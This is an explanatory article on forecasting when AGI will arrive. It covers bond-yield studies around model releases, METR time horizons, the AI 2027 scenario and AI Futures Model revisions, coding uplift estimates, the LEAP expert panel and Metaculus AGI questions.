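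His 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), reaches the opposite result, with the safe interest rate falling to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. The difference comes from who gains from AI. If AI enriches shareholders and threatens everyone else's wages, the people who set the price of safe bonds may expect to become poorer. They then save more, even though the economy is booming.

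### Bond yields around model releases

To test directly how investors react to AI news, Andrews and Farboodi measured US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The original argument predicts that yields would rise if investors took progress in AI as a sign of explosive growth or extinction. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

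To test whether chance could explain this, the two economists drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Using a window of 15 trading days on either side of each release, and correcting for having tested many bonds, they found that movements as large as the real ones would occur by chance about 4% of the time. With a window of 30 days, the figure is 13%, too high to rule out chance. The result is stronger for the 17 releases around which Metaculus forecasters moved their AGI date earlier. Yields showed no significant change around the other 13.

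In the standard model, the average release would have lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points across all 30 releases. It is hard to believe three years of rapid progress in AI made investors that much more pessimistic about the economy, and Andrews and Farboodi consider the model's assumptions implausible. A falling fear of extinction would also lower yields, but it can't be the whole explanation. Extinction would make both ordinary and inflation-linked bonds worthless, so a change in its probability should not change the ratio of their prices, but that ratio did change for longer bonds.

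Maresca's second model fits the fall in yields better, as does the possibility that AI enriches wealthy people who save most of their gains. Another proposed explanation is that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, but the cost of insuring against a US default showed little systematic change around the releases. PIMCO, an asset manager, thinks AI may hold real rates down for some years even if it eventually raises growth.

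The finding itself may not be reliable. Nvidia sells chips to several of these companies, yet its share price mostly moved as it did around random dates, which is odd if the releases changed investors' minds about AI. None of the explanations clearly accounts for why disappointing releases did not push yields up. A related study by Daniel Björkegren found that yields rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

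If good news about AI lowers yields, we cannot infer from the level of interest rates in 2025 or 2026 whether investors expect AGI or slow progress. This is less of a problem for the argument that expecting extinction would raise rates, because a bond is worthless to a dead investor regardless of who gains from AI in the meantime. But rising demand for safe assets could still hide that increase.

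## AI 2027 and the AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project starts its forecasts from how capable AI already is, which base rates leave out. It extrapolates measurements of how well AI writes software to estimate when AI companies could do without human programmers. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. The authors have since revised their dates several times, first later and then earlier. In November 2026 they expected AI to surpass human AI researchers during 2027.

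### METR's time horizon

Most of these forecasts rely on a measurement by METR. METR collects tasks, mainly in software engineering and machine learning, and times skilled people on them or estimates how long they would need. It then has an AI model attempt the tasks and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

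Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is one hour, and it succeeds at 20% of 16-hour tasks. The hours refer to human work, so a model with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

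Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but the estimated doubling time depends on which years are included. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 89 days for the period since 2024, before a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Eleven doublings turn a one-hour horizon into 2,048 hours, roughly a working year.

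| Doubling time | Whose estimate | Time for eleven doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Greenblatt, long-run trend | 6.3 years |
| 185 days | Greenblatt, 2024 | 5.6 years |
| 135 days | Greenblatt, 2025 | 4.1 years |
| 4 months | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | 3.7 years |
| 89 days | METR, since 2024 | 2.7 years |

By early 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks, so the tasks no longer distinguished them well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because METR has few very long tasks and has often guessed how long they would take a person. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6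 doublings, which is more than a year of progress even at four months per doubling. In May 2026 METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks whose results are easy to check, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then have a horizon of about 240 hours on easily checked tasks, but only four to six hours on the companies' internal tasks. The shorter horizon is more relevant to forecasting when those companies could do without engineers.

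Redwood Research thought this second gap was not growing quickly. The writer Ramez Naam disagrees in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmarks favor tidy tasks that a machine can grade. Using internal OpenAI data, he finds that the 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either AI 2027 or extensions of METR's trend predicted. If he is right, forecasts that extend METR's trend predict automation too early, and the error grows every month.

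### How AI 2027 turned the trend into a date

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes the scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, and in 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

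The group never agreed on 2027 as its median. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, his median for AGI had moved to 2028. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder", a milestone slightly more demanding than the automated coder, was 2030.

A technical forecast published alongside the scenario estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive. One of its methods started from the best 80% horizon of early 2025, about 15 minutes, and calculated when the trend would reach a horizon long enough for a superhuman coder. It also accounted for AI speeding up research. Many of its simulations assumed that each doubling of the horizon would take 10% less time than the one before.

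That assumption has a large effect. The table shows how long it takes to reach a horizon of one month of work (167 hours) if the first doubling takes six months.

| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 56 months | 38 months |
| 15 seconds | 92 months | 48 months |

A model that starts 60 times weaker arrives three years later if the doubling time is constant, but only ten months later if doubling times shrink. With shrinking doubling times, infinitely many doublings take a total of 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after five years from any starting point.

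The blogger titotal criticized this curve in June 2025 in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He objected that the curve's shape largely determined the result, that the team had given little justification for it, and that it fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly. Lifland conceded several mistakes, and the team revised the model. But Lifland defended the idea of an accelerating trend, arguing that an AI able to do every task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which an ordinary exponential never reaches.

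Lifland's argument shows that the trend must steepen at some point if AI is to match people at tasks of every length, but not that the steepening had begun by 2025 or that 10% per doubling is the right amount. The AI Futures Project now lists the acceleration among the method's "huge weaknesses", because forecasters disagree strongly about it and get very different dates as a result. It adds that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

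Lifland had not fully trusted the model. Its median date for the arrival of a superhuman coder was December 2028, and he added more than a year to allow for errors he could not identify. He now thinks his later date looks more accurate than the model's.

### The model of December 2025

The AI Futures Model replaced the earlier forecast in December 2025. It simulates the growth of effective compute and, at each level, estimates how much of the coding AI can do and how much this speeds up research. The authors initially used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would require. The new model put the automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was then late 2029 and Lifland's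 was early 2032, by the group's later account. (The original publication gave mid-2032 for Lifland.)

Both dates moved earlier again three months later, in April 2026, when the AI Futures Project reported medians of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. Both had previously assumed that the time horizon doubled every 5.5 months. After METR revised its task suite and tested new models, Kokotajlo switched to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. If the rate stays constant, ten doublings take 40 months at Kokotajlo's new pace instead of 55.

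Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months. The faster doubling time reflects new measurements, but the lower requirement is a judgment about how to interpret them, and no test available in 2026 could show whether one year or three is correct.

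### Coding uplift

In August 2026 the team added a method that avoids choosing a required time horizon. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group tracks the quantity (uplift − 1) and assumes that it grows exponentially. If u is the present uplift, d the doubling time and U the uplift at which the automated coder arrives, the wait is

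d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The group's calculator gives May 2028. Each of the other rows below changes one of his values.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift at automated coder | Wait from August 2026 | Date |
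|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | 42 months | Early 2030 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months | April 2030 |

The forecast date depends little on the uplift required for the automated coder. The full AI Futures Model uses an uplift of 32, which adds less than four months. This low sensitivity is the method's main advantage over time horizons. The present uplift affects the date much more, and the evidence for it conflicts. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 reported an average of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks its result is too low because engineers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a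 lower bound.

The five-month doubling time comes partly from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, which would mean doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo lengthened it further out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

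The group acknowledges that employees probably exaggerate, but argues that this would distort the growth rate only if the exaggeration had increased. That is fair if the two surveys are otherwise comparable, but the 1.25 is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean from a later survey. Because the estimate uses only two data points, a difference in who answered or how Anthropic averaged the answers could easily change the doubling time by a month or two.

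One reader of the August update questioned whether uplift can be used to identify the automated coder. If AI did 95% of coding work instantly but could not do the remaining 5%, engineers would work 20 times as fast, but a company that fired them would finish nothing. The full model avoids this case by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, because its authors consider the alternative unrealistic. They may be right, but since the model assumes this, rising uplift alone cannot confirm that AI is getting close to working without engineers.

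### Do the methods confirm one another?

The third method relates the annual revenue of the leading AI developer to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the index rises by about 15 points a year. The group expects revenue growth to slow somewhat and uses a median of five- to sevenfold a year. It then guesses the leading company's annual revenue when the automated coder arrives. At sixfold growth, a tenfold error in that guess moves the date by about 15 months. The method also leaves out changes in profit margins and in the share of a company's computing power used to serve customers.

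The time-horizon method extends METR's trend to a required task length, as it did in April. Each author weights the three methods, giving the most weight to uplift, and the model combines them.

The methods produced similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is weak support because all three results come from the same model, with the same assumptions about growth in effective compute, so a slowdown in computing would delay all of them. The same people also chose the required horizon, uplift and revenue, and they admit that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results first, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output before setting his values. The agreement still has some value, since AI companies' revenue could have stagnated while their models' benchmark scores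 rose, and it didn't.

The authors also disagreed about how wide the range should be. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives these dates for the automated coder, including those of their colleague Brendan Halstead.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
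| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The 10% dates are five months apart and the 90% dates forty years. In a reply to a reader, an author at the AI Futures Project explained that growth in computing and in the number of human researchers slows in later years. If the automated coder does not arrive soon, each step toward it therefore takes longer, and the uncertainty spreads over more years.

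### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 made dated predictions about revenue, benchmarks, computing and coding, so its authors can compare it with events. They estimated that events in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August 2026, they raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. They then used the pace as another way to forecast. AI 2027 starts in spring 2025 and reaches the automated coder about 1.75 years later, around the beginning of 2027. At 75% of that pace, it would take 1.75 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 2.3 years, which gives mid-2027. At 60%, the date is early 2028.

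The result depends on which predictions are included. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that by the authors' own estimate, coding uplift had reached only 17% of what they predicted, while revenue had reached 80%. The average of 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-center construction, which are weaker evidence of AI's usefulness. At 17% of the predicted pace, the same formula would give 2035 for the arrival of the automated coder. An AI 2027 author replied that revenue had since risen above the prediction.

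Part of the increase to 70–90% may come from changes in the grading. In August the team dropped some older predictions, began estimating uplift for public and internal models separately, and lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario. AI 2027's largest error among the graded predictions was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey the team had chosen. AI 2027 also expected the Chinese government to have consolidated the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the team saw no sign of this. The team considers the early 2026 chapter, on the automation of coding, one of the most accurate.

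### The November 2026 update

On 5 November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded its AI was improving roughly twice as fast as in previous years, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it said could help competitors, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning.

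Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates much earlier. They calculated that METR's estimates imply a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone, about five months ahead of AI 2027. (If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, AI accounts for about 0.7.) Speeding up progress 1.7-fold takes more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing power for experiments. In August, the chance of such a speedup by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

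The update focuses on a new milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. It is reached roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without any AI. The authors estimated when that would happen in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
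| Extend the labor uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The earliest date is probably the least reliable. The simulations that pass the filter are a small minority with unusual settings. If the model missed the speedup because of a structural fault, those settings match the data for the wrong reason. The authors looked for the cause of the error but found no firm answer. When they also required the simulations to match a speedup of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. The other methods are simpler, but several use figures from Anthropic or reports from its employees, so they share much of the same evidence.

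All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Some readers who take the METR study seriously are less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%, but unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Naam's evidence that real-world horizons are growing slowly doesn't directly contradict METR's, because he had little data from Anthropic.

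### Medians by milestone

The group's published medians moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, but they refer to different milestones. The April 2025 row for AGI and the August 2025 figure come from Kokotajlo's public statements at the time.

| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | – |
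| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Press reports sometimes treat these milestones as the same thing. The Japanese editor Isshiki (2026) asked in a headline whether AGI would come in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034 (*AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*). The 2031 date was the December model's estimate for the automated coder, which could arrive well before AGI. A reader comparing "AGI in 2031" with Kokotajlo's earlier "AGI in 2028" would misjudge the size of the delay.

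The assumptions behind the dates have also changed. Since August, the authors have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, their documentation implied that they allowed for slowdowns from regulation and other non-technical causes, but some of them had assumed none. The November authors also call for an industry-wide pause. If companies agreed to one, the superhuman AI researcher could arrive long after 2027 without proving the forecast wrong.

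### From the automated coder to AGI

An automated coder may still need people to choose its experiments, but a superhuman AI researcher does not. The last stage is top-expert-dominating AI, the group's name for AGI. In the model, each stage speeds up the research that leads to the next. The November update gives a 35% to 65% chance that the last stage arrives before 2028.

Forecasters have less evidence for these later steps than for the first. For the first step, they can track time horizons and coding uplift from month to month and correct their estimates, as the AI Futures Project has done. Nobody has yet observed research run entirely by AI, so forecasts of how fast the later steps will go depend mostly on assumptions about how much improvements in AI speed up further improvement. An error in the forecast date of the automated coder also carries over into every later date.

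The authors' adjustments in August show how unsettled this part of the model is. They slowed it down after realizing they had ignored the time needed to retrain an AI system before it can benefit from a better algorithm. Lifland then sped up his own forecast because the model omits AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. For a similar reason, Halstead capped the time from automated coder to AGI at ten, five or two years in most of his simulations. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of them, in case some research steps must happen one after another and cannot go faster.

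Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the METR study gives no reason to expect a quick step from an excellent AI researcher to AI that excels at everything else. The study concerns AI's contribution to AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt that this later step would be quick. They expect progress to depend on things such as data from other fields, which faster AI research may not provide. Tadepalli had first largely endorsed METR's findings, but later concluded that forecasters were reading too much into them.

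This objection is strongest against the 35% to 65% estimate for AGI before 2028. A developer can test a coding model by running the programs it writes, but may need months or years to learn whether a business strategy or medical treatment worked. The AI Futures Project could reply that a superhuman researcher might find ways to learn from much less data. That is possible, but neither the METR study nor the trends in coding can show how long it would take.

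## Expert panels, superforecasters and Metaculus

The AI Futures Project's dates come from a few people who study the question full time and share a model. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of several hundred experts and skilled forecasters, and the website Metaculus takes forecasts from anyone who signs up. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert expected AGI around 2050, if it comes this century. By October, Metaculus users had moved their date to 2030.

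### Who sits on the panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has answered a new set of questions roughly every month since summer 2025. It began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. AI Impacts invites every author it can reach, whereas LEAP looks for people with standing in their fields. Most of its economists and just over half of its computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

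The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers it reweights to match the US population. This lets it check whether knowledge of AI or skill in forecasting changes the answers. In the first three waves, experts' answers varied little by field. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. People in the AI industry were not noticeably more optimistic than economists. But the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the questions.

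The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar gap in its eighth survey wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

### The AGI question

In the same wave, panelists answered a question about AGI under the institute's strict definition, which requires AI to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AGI would therefore be delayed if AI lagged in even one. A footnote in the institute's summary instead defines the test as outperforming "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". That version requires more skill but allows exceptions, so a panelist could reasonably give it a different date.

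Panelists first estimated the chance that more than half of them will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then estimated the year this would happen, assuming it does. Superforecasters and experts both gave a median chance of 80%, but the median year was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

Without that assumption, the experts' estimated chance of AGI by 2050 falls from 50% to about 40%, and their median year moves to about 2057. Their estimate falls from 25% to 20% for 2039, and from 75% to 60% for 2065. The superforecasters' estimate for 2047 is about 40%.

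The more a panelist doubts that AGI will arrive this century, the more the condition changes her median year. If she gives it a 60% chance, her overall chance doesn't reach 50% until her conditional chance reaches 83%. If she gives it 45%, she has no median year before 2100, but she can still answer "2040" to the second question and make the published date earlier.

These figures are approximate because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. For example, three panelists might give AGI a 95%, 80% and 50% chance of arriving before 2100. Their chances that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100 at all, might be 90%, 50% and 30%, in some order. The panel's median overall chance for 2050 then depends on which panelist gave which conditional answer.

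| AGI before 2100 | By 2050 if so (case A) | Overall by 2050 (case A) | By 2050 if so (case B) | Overall by 2050 (case B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 47.5% | 30% | 28.5% |
| 80% | 90% | 72% | 90% | 72% |
| 50% | 30% | 15% | 50% | 25% |
| Median: 80% | Median: 50% | Median: 47.5% | Median: 50% | Median: 28.5% |

The product of the medians is 40% in both cases, which is wrong. It would be exactly right if ranking the panelists by how likely they thought AGI was gave the same order as ranking them by how soon they expected it. Real panelists' rankings probably come fairly close to matching, so 40% is a sensible estimate. The institute could calculate the true figure by multiplying each person's two answers and then taking the median.

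Two later waves covered other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on the ninth wave, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports on the tenth. Neither report's summary gives a new date for AGI.

The forecasting group Sentinel gave a median date of 2039 for superintelligence, with a range from 2028 to 2050, assuming that neither governments nor companies slow AI down and that no catastrophe intervenes. This median is eight years earlier than LEAP's superforecasters expect AGI, a less demanding milestone. One reader asked Sentinel for a more concrete definition of superintelligence, and without one it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from Sentinel's assumptions.

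### How far apart the panelists are

The 26-year range from 2039 to 2065 measures a typical expert's own uncertainty, not the disagreement among experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across all the questions in the early waves, individual uncertainty and disagreement among experts each accounted for roughly half of the total variation.

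Suppose one expert expects AGI in 2040, another expects it in 2060, and each allows a standard deviation of ten years. The variance within each forecast is 10² = 100, and the variance between the two central dates is also 100. The total is 200, which gives a standard deviation of about 14 years. If the two experts agreed on a central date, the standard deviation would still be ten years. If AGI forecasts follow this pattern, the range for the whole panel would be about 37 years wide with the disagreement and 26 without it.

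The experts disagreed widely about mathematics. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

The panel's dates suggest that many members expect AGI to remain difficult long after AI can write software well. Superforecasters expect AI to handle a day's software work reliably by 2028 but put AGI 19 years later. The experts' two dates are 20 years apart. Forecasters who expect automated coding to lead quickly to everything else would disagree with so long a gap. On average, experts also gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, but their median overall chance of AGI by 2039 is only about 20%. Means and medians are not strictly comparable, but some panelists apparently expect enormous effects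 from AI that still falls short of the definition of AGI.

Government policy is another source of disagreement. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Panelists who expected this early pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they saw as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected it late argued that voluntary restraint by companies makes state action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it. LEAP's definition of AGI requires commercial availability, so a ban on release could delay AGI by that definition even if a company were already running the system internally.

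### Metaculus and its two questions

Metaculus combines forecasts from its users, who can be anyone, into a single community prediction. The site scores forecasts and tracks each user's record, which gives people a reason to update their forecasts, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. To predict a date, it averages users' probability curves, much as AI Impacts does, but gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus also employs professional forecasters, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* indicates that they do better than the crowd on questions that have resolved.

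Metaculus hoped to narrow the ranges given by expert surveys, which *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* cites as running from 2040 to well past 2100. This required a precise test. In January 2020, a user named Anthony (2020) set a fairly easy one in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and a harder question followed in August. Both questions require a single unified system to meet every criterion.

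| | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on sentences with ambiguous pronouns, and reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics after training on fewer than ten such exams | Score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions |
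| Physical or game skill | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complex model car from instructions |
| Programming | None | Solve 90% of interview-level problems at the first attempt |

Judges in an adversarial Turing test try to expose the machine. Manifold's play-money market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the general question, including this requirement in full.

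A system could have all the abilities in the left-hand column and still not resolve the question, because someone has to demonstrate those abilities. AI companies gain little by teaching their best model an Atari game from the 1980s, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams. One bettor in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* gave Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified system" rule as reasons for betting against it.

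### How the Metaculus dates moved

The table lists each median and the date it was read. The range in brackets, where available, covers the middle 50% of the probability. The reading in the oldest copy may be from somewhat before the copy's date.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | – | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 (December 2025 to May 2030) | – |
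| 9 August 2025 | – | July 2032 (November 2027 to December 2041) |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 to June 2030) | – |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| About March 2026 | April 2028 | August 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) |
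| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

The weak question has a longer history of predicted dates that passed without a result. Its median was once 18 October 2025 and at another time January 2026. From July 2025 to June 2026, the median shifted almost 14 months further into the future, even though AI models improved a great deal in that time.

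The passage of time alone could have caused this delay, without forecasters becoming more pessimistic about AI. In July 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) gave a 25% chance that a qualifying system would arrive by 28 December. When that date passed and nobody had shown that a system qualified, forecasters had to remove that quarter of the probability. The new median should then fall halfway through the remaining 75%, where the July curve reaches 25% + 37.5% = 62.5%. That curve reached 50% in May 2027 and 75% in May 2030, which puts 62.5% in roughly the second half of 2028. The median in a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, April 2028, is slightly earlier.

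The result for the general question was different. Its median moved 27 months later between the first two readings, from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) and a Metaculus copy from August 2025. Even if a tenth of the earlier probability had expired by then, the same calculation would move the median by only about a year and a half, so expectations probably changed, at least among participants. The number of forecasters also rose from 1,499 to 1,741, and newcomers with later dates may account for some of the shift. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his own AGI forecast later during the same months.

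Metaculus users could vote on which factors might move the forecast date for weakly general AI, but their votes explain little about the forecast. By October 2025, the two most popular factors were a Chinese war over Taiwan, with 27 votes, and an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna, with 22.

Both medians then moved sharply earlier. Between June and October 2026, Metaculus's median for general AI moved from February 2033 to November 2030, undoing most of the earlier delay. The criteria had not become easier, so forecasters' expectations had changed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that around the same time AI reached 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and apparently solved a Millennium Prize problem. Neither result helps with the criterion that a robot assemble a model car, which suggests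 that forecasters expect robotics to improve quickly too. The October median was recorded ten days before METR's study of Anthropic's research, so it may have moved since.

In that reading, more than a quarter of the probability for the weak question lies before 24 September 2026, a date already a month past. Some users may think an existing system qualifies and that Metaculus will eventually recognize it. Others may not have updated their forecasts.

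A related Metaculus question points to another inconsistency. Its 357 forecasters put superintelligence a median of 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding 28 months to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI. Medians don't strictly add, and the groups differ in size, but it is still odd for superintelligence to come before general AI. The most likely explanation is that people answering the superintelligence question were counting from a milestone closer to ordinary AGI than to the weak question's exam scores and Atari game.

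### Incentives over decades

Metaculus's scoring system gives users little reason to work hard on long-range AGI forecasts, because the scores may take decades to arrive. Its general AGI question can stay open until the end of 2199, and a user who expects AGI in 2045 must wait almost two decades to learn whether she was right. If AGI has transformed the world by then, she will hardly care about her score. Most users probably still answer honestly.

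The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* lists methods to "incentivize truthful long-run forecasts" among its projects. One way to score such forecasts sooner is to ask panelists to predict what their colleagues will say on a fixed date. In LEAP's first wave, experts predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid AI progress best matched reality. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the predicted share of the panel is not the probability of the scenario. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario sees no chance that a majority will choose it. The institute corrected the wording and maintained that the main findings were unaffected.

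The AGI question avoids this error because panelists estimate the probability of a majority vote, but they are still predicting opinion. A panelist who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks skeptical colleagues will deny it until 2050 should answer 2050. The institute also plans to run LEAP only through 2028, so it is unclear who would vote after that.

Questions that resolve soon are easier to score. In the eighth wave, experts and superforecasters predicted that the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 would be 3.4 and 3.5 hours, respectively. METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Panelists can learn from such a result within weeks that they are expecting too little progress, though it is weaker evidence about whether AGI will take another 20 years.

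Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on the near-term questions that *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk* scored in 2025, and both beat educated members of the public. Forecasters who practice on short-range questions learn habits that should help at any range, such as starting from base rates, revising often and reading the resolution criteria closely. But geopolitical forecasters also learn that most things change little in a year, which can mislead them about a technology whose abilities double every few months.

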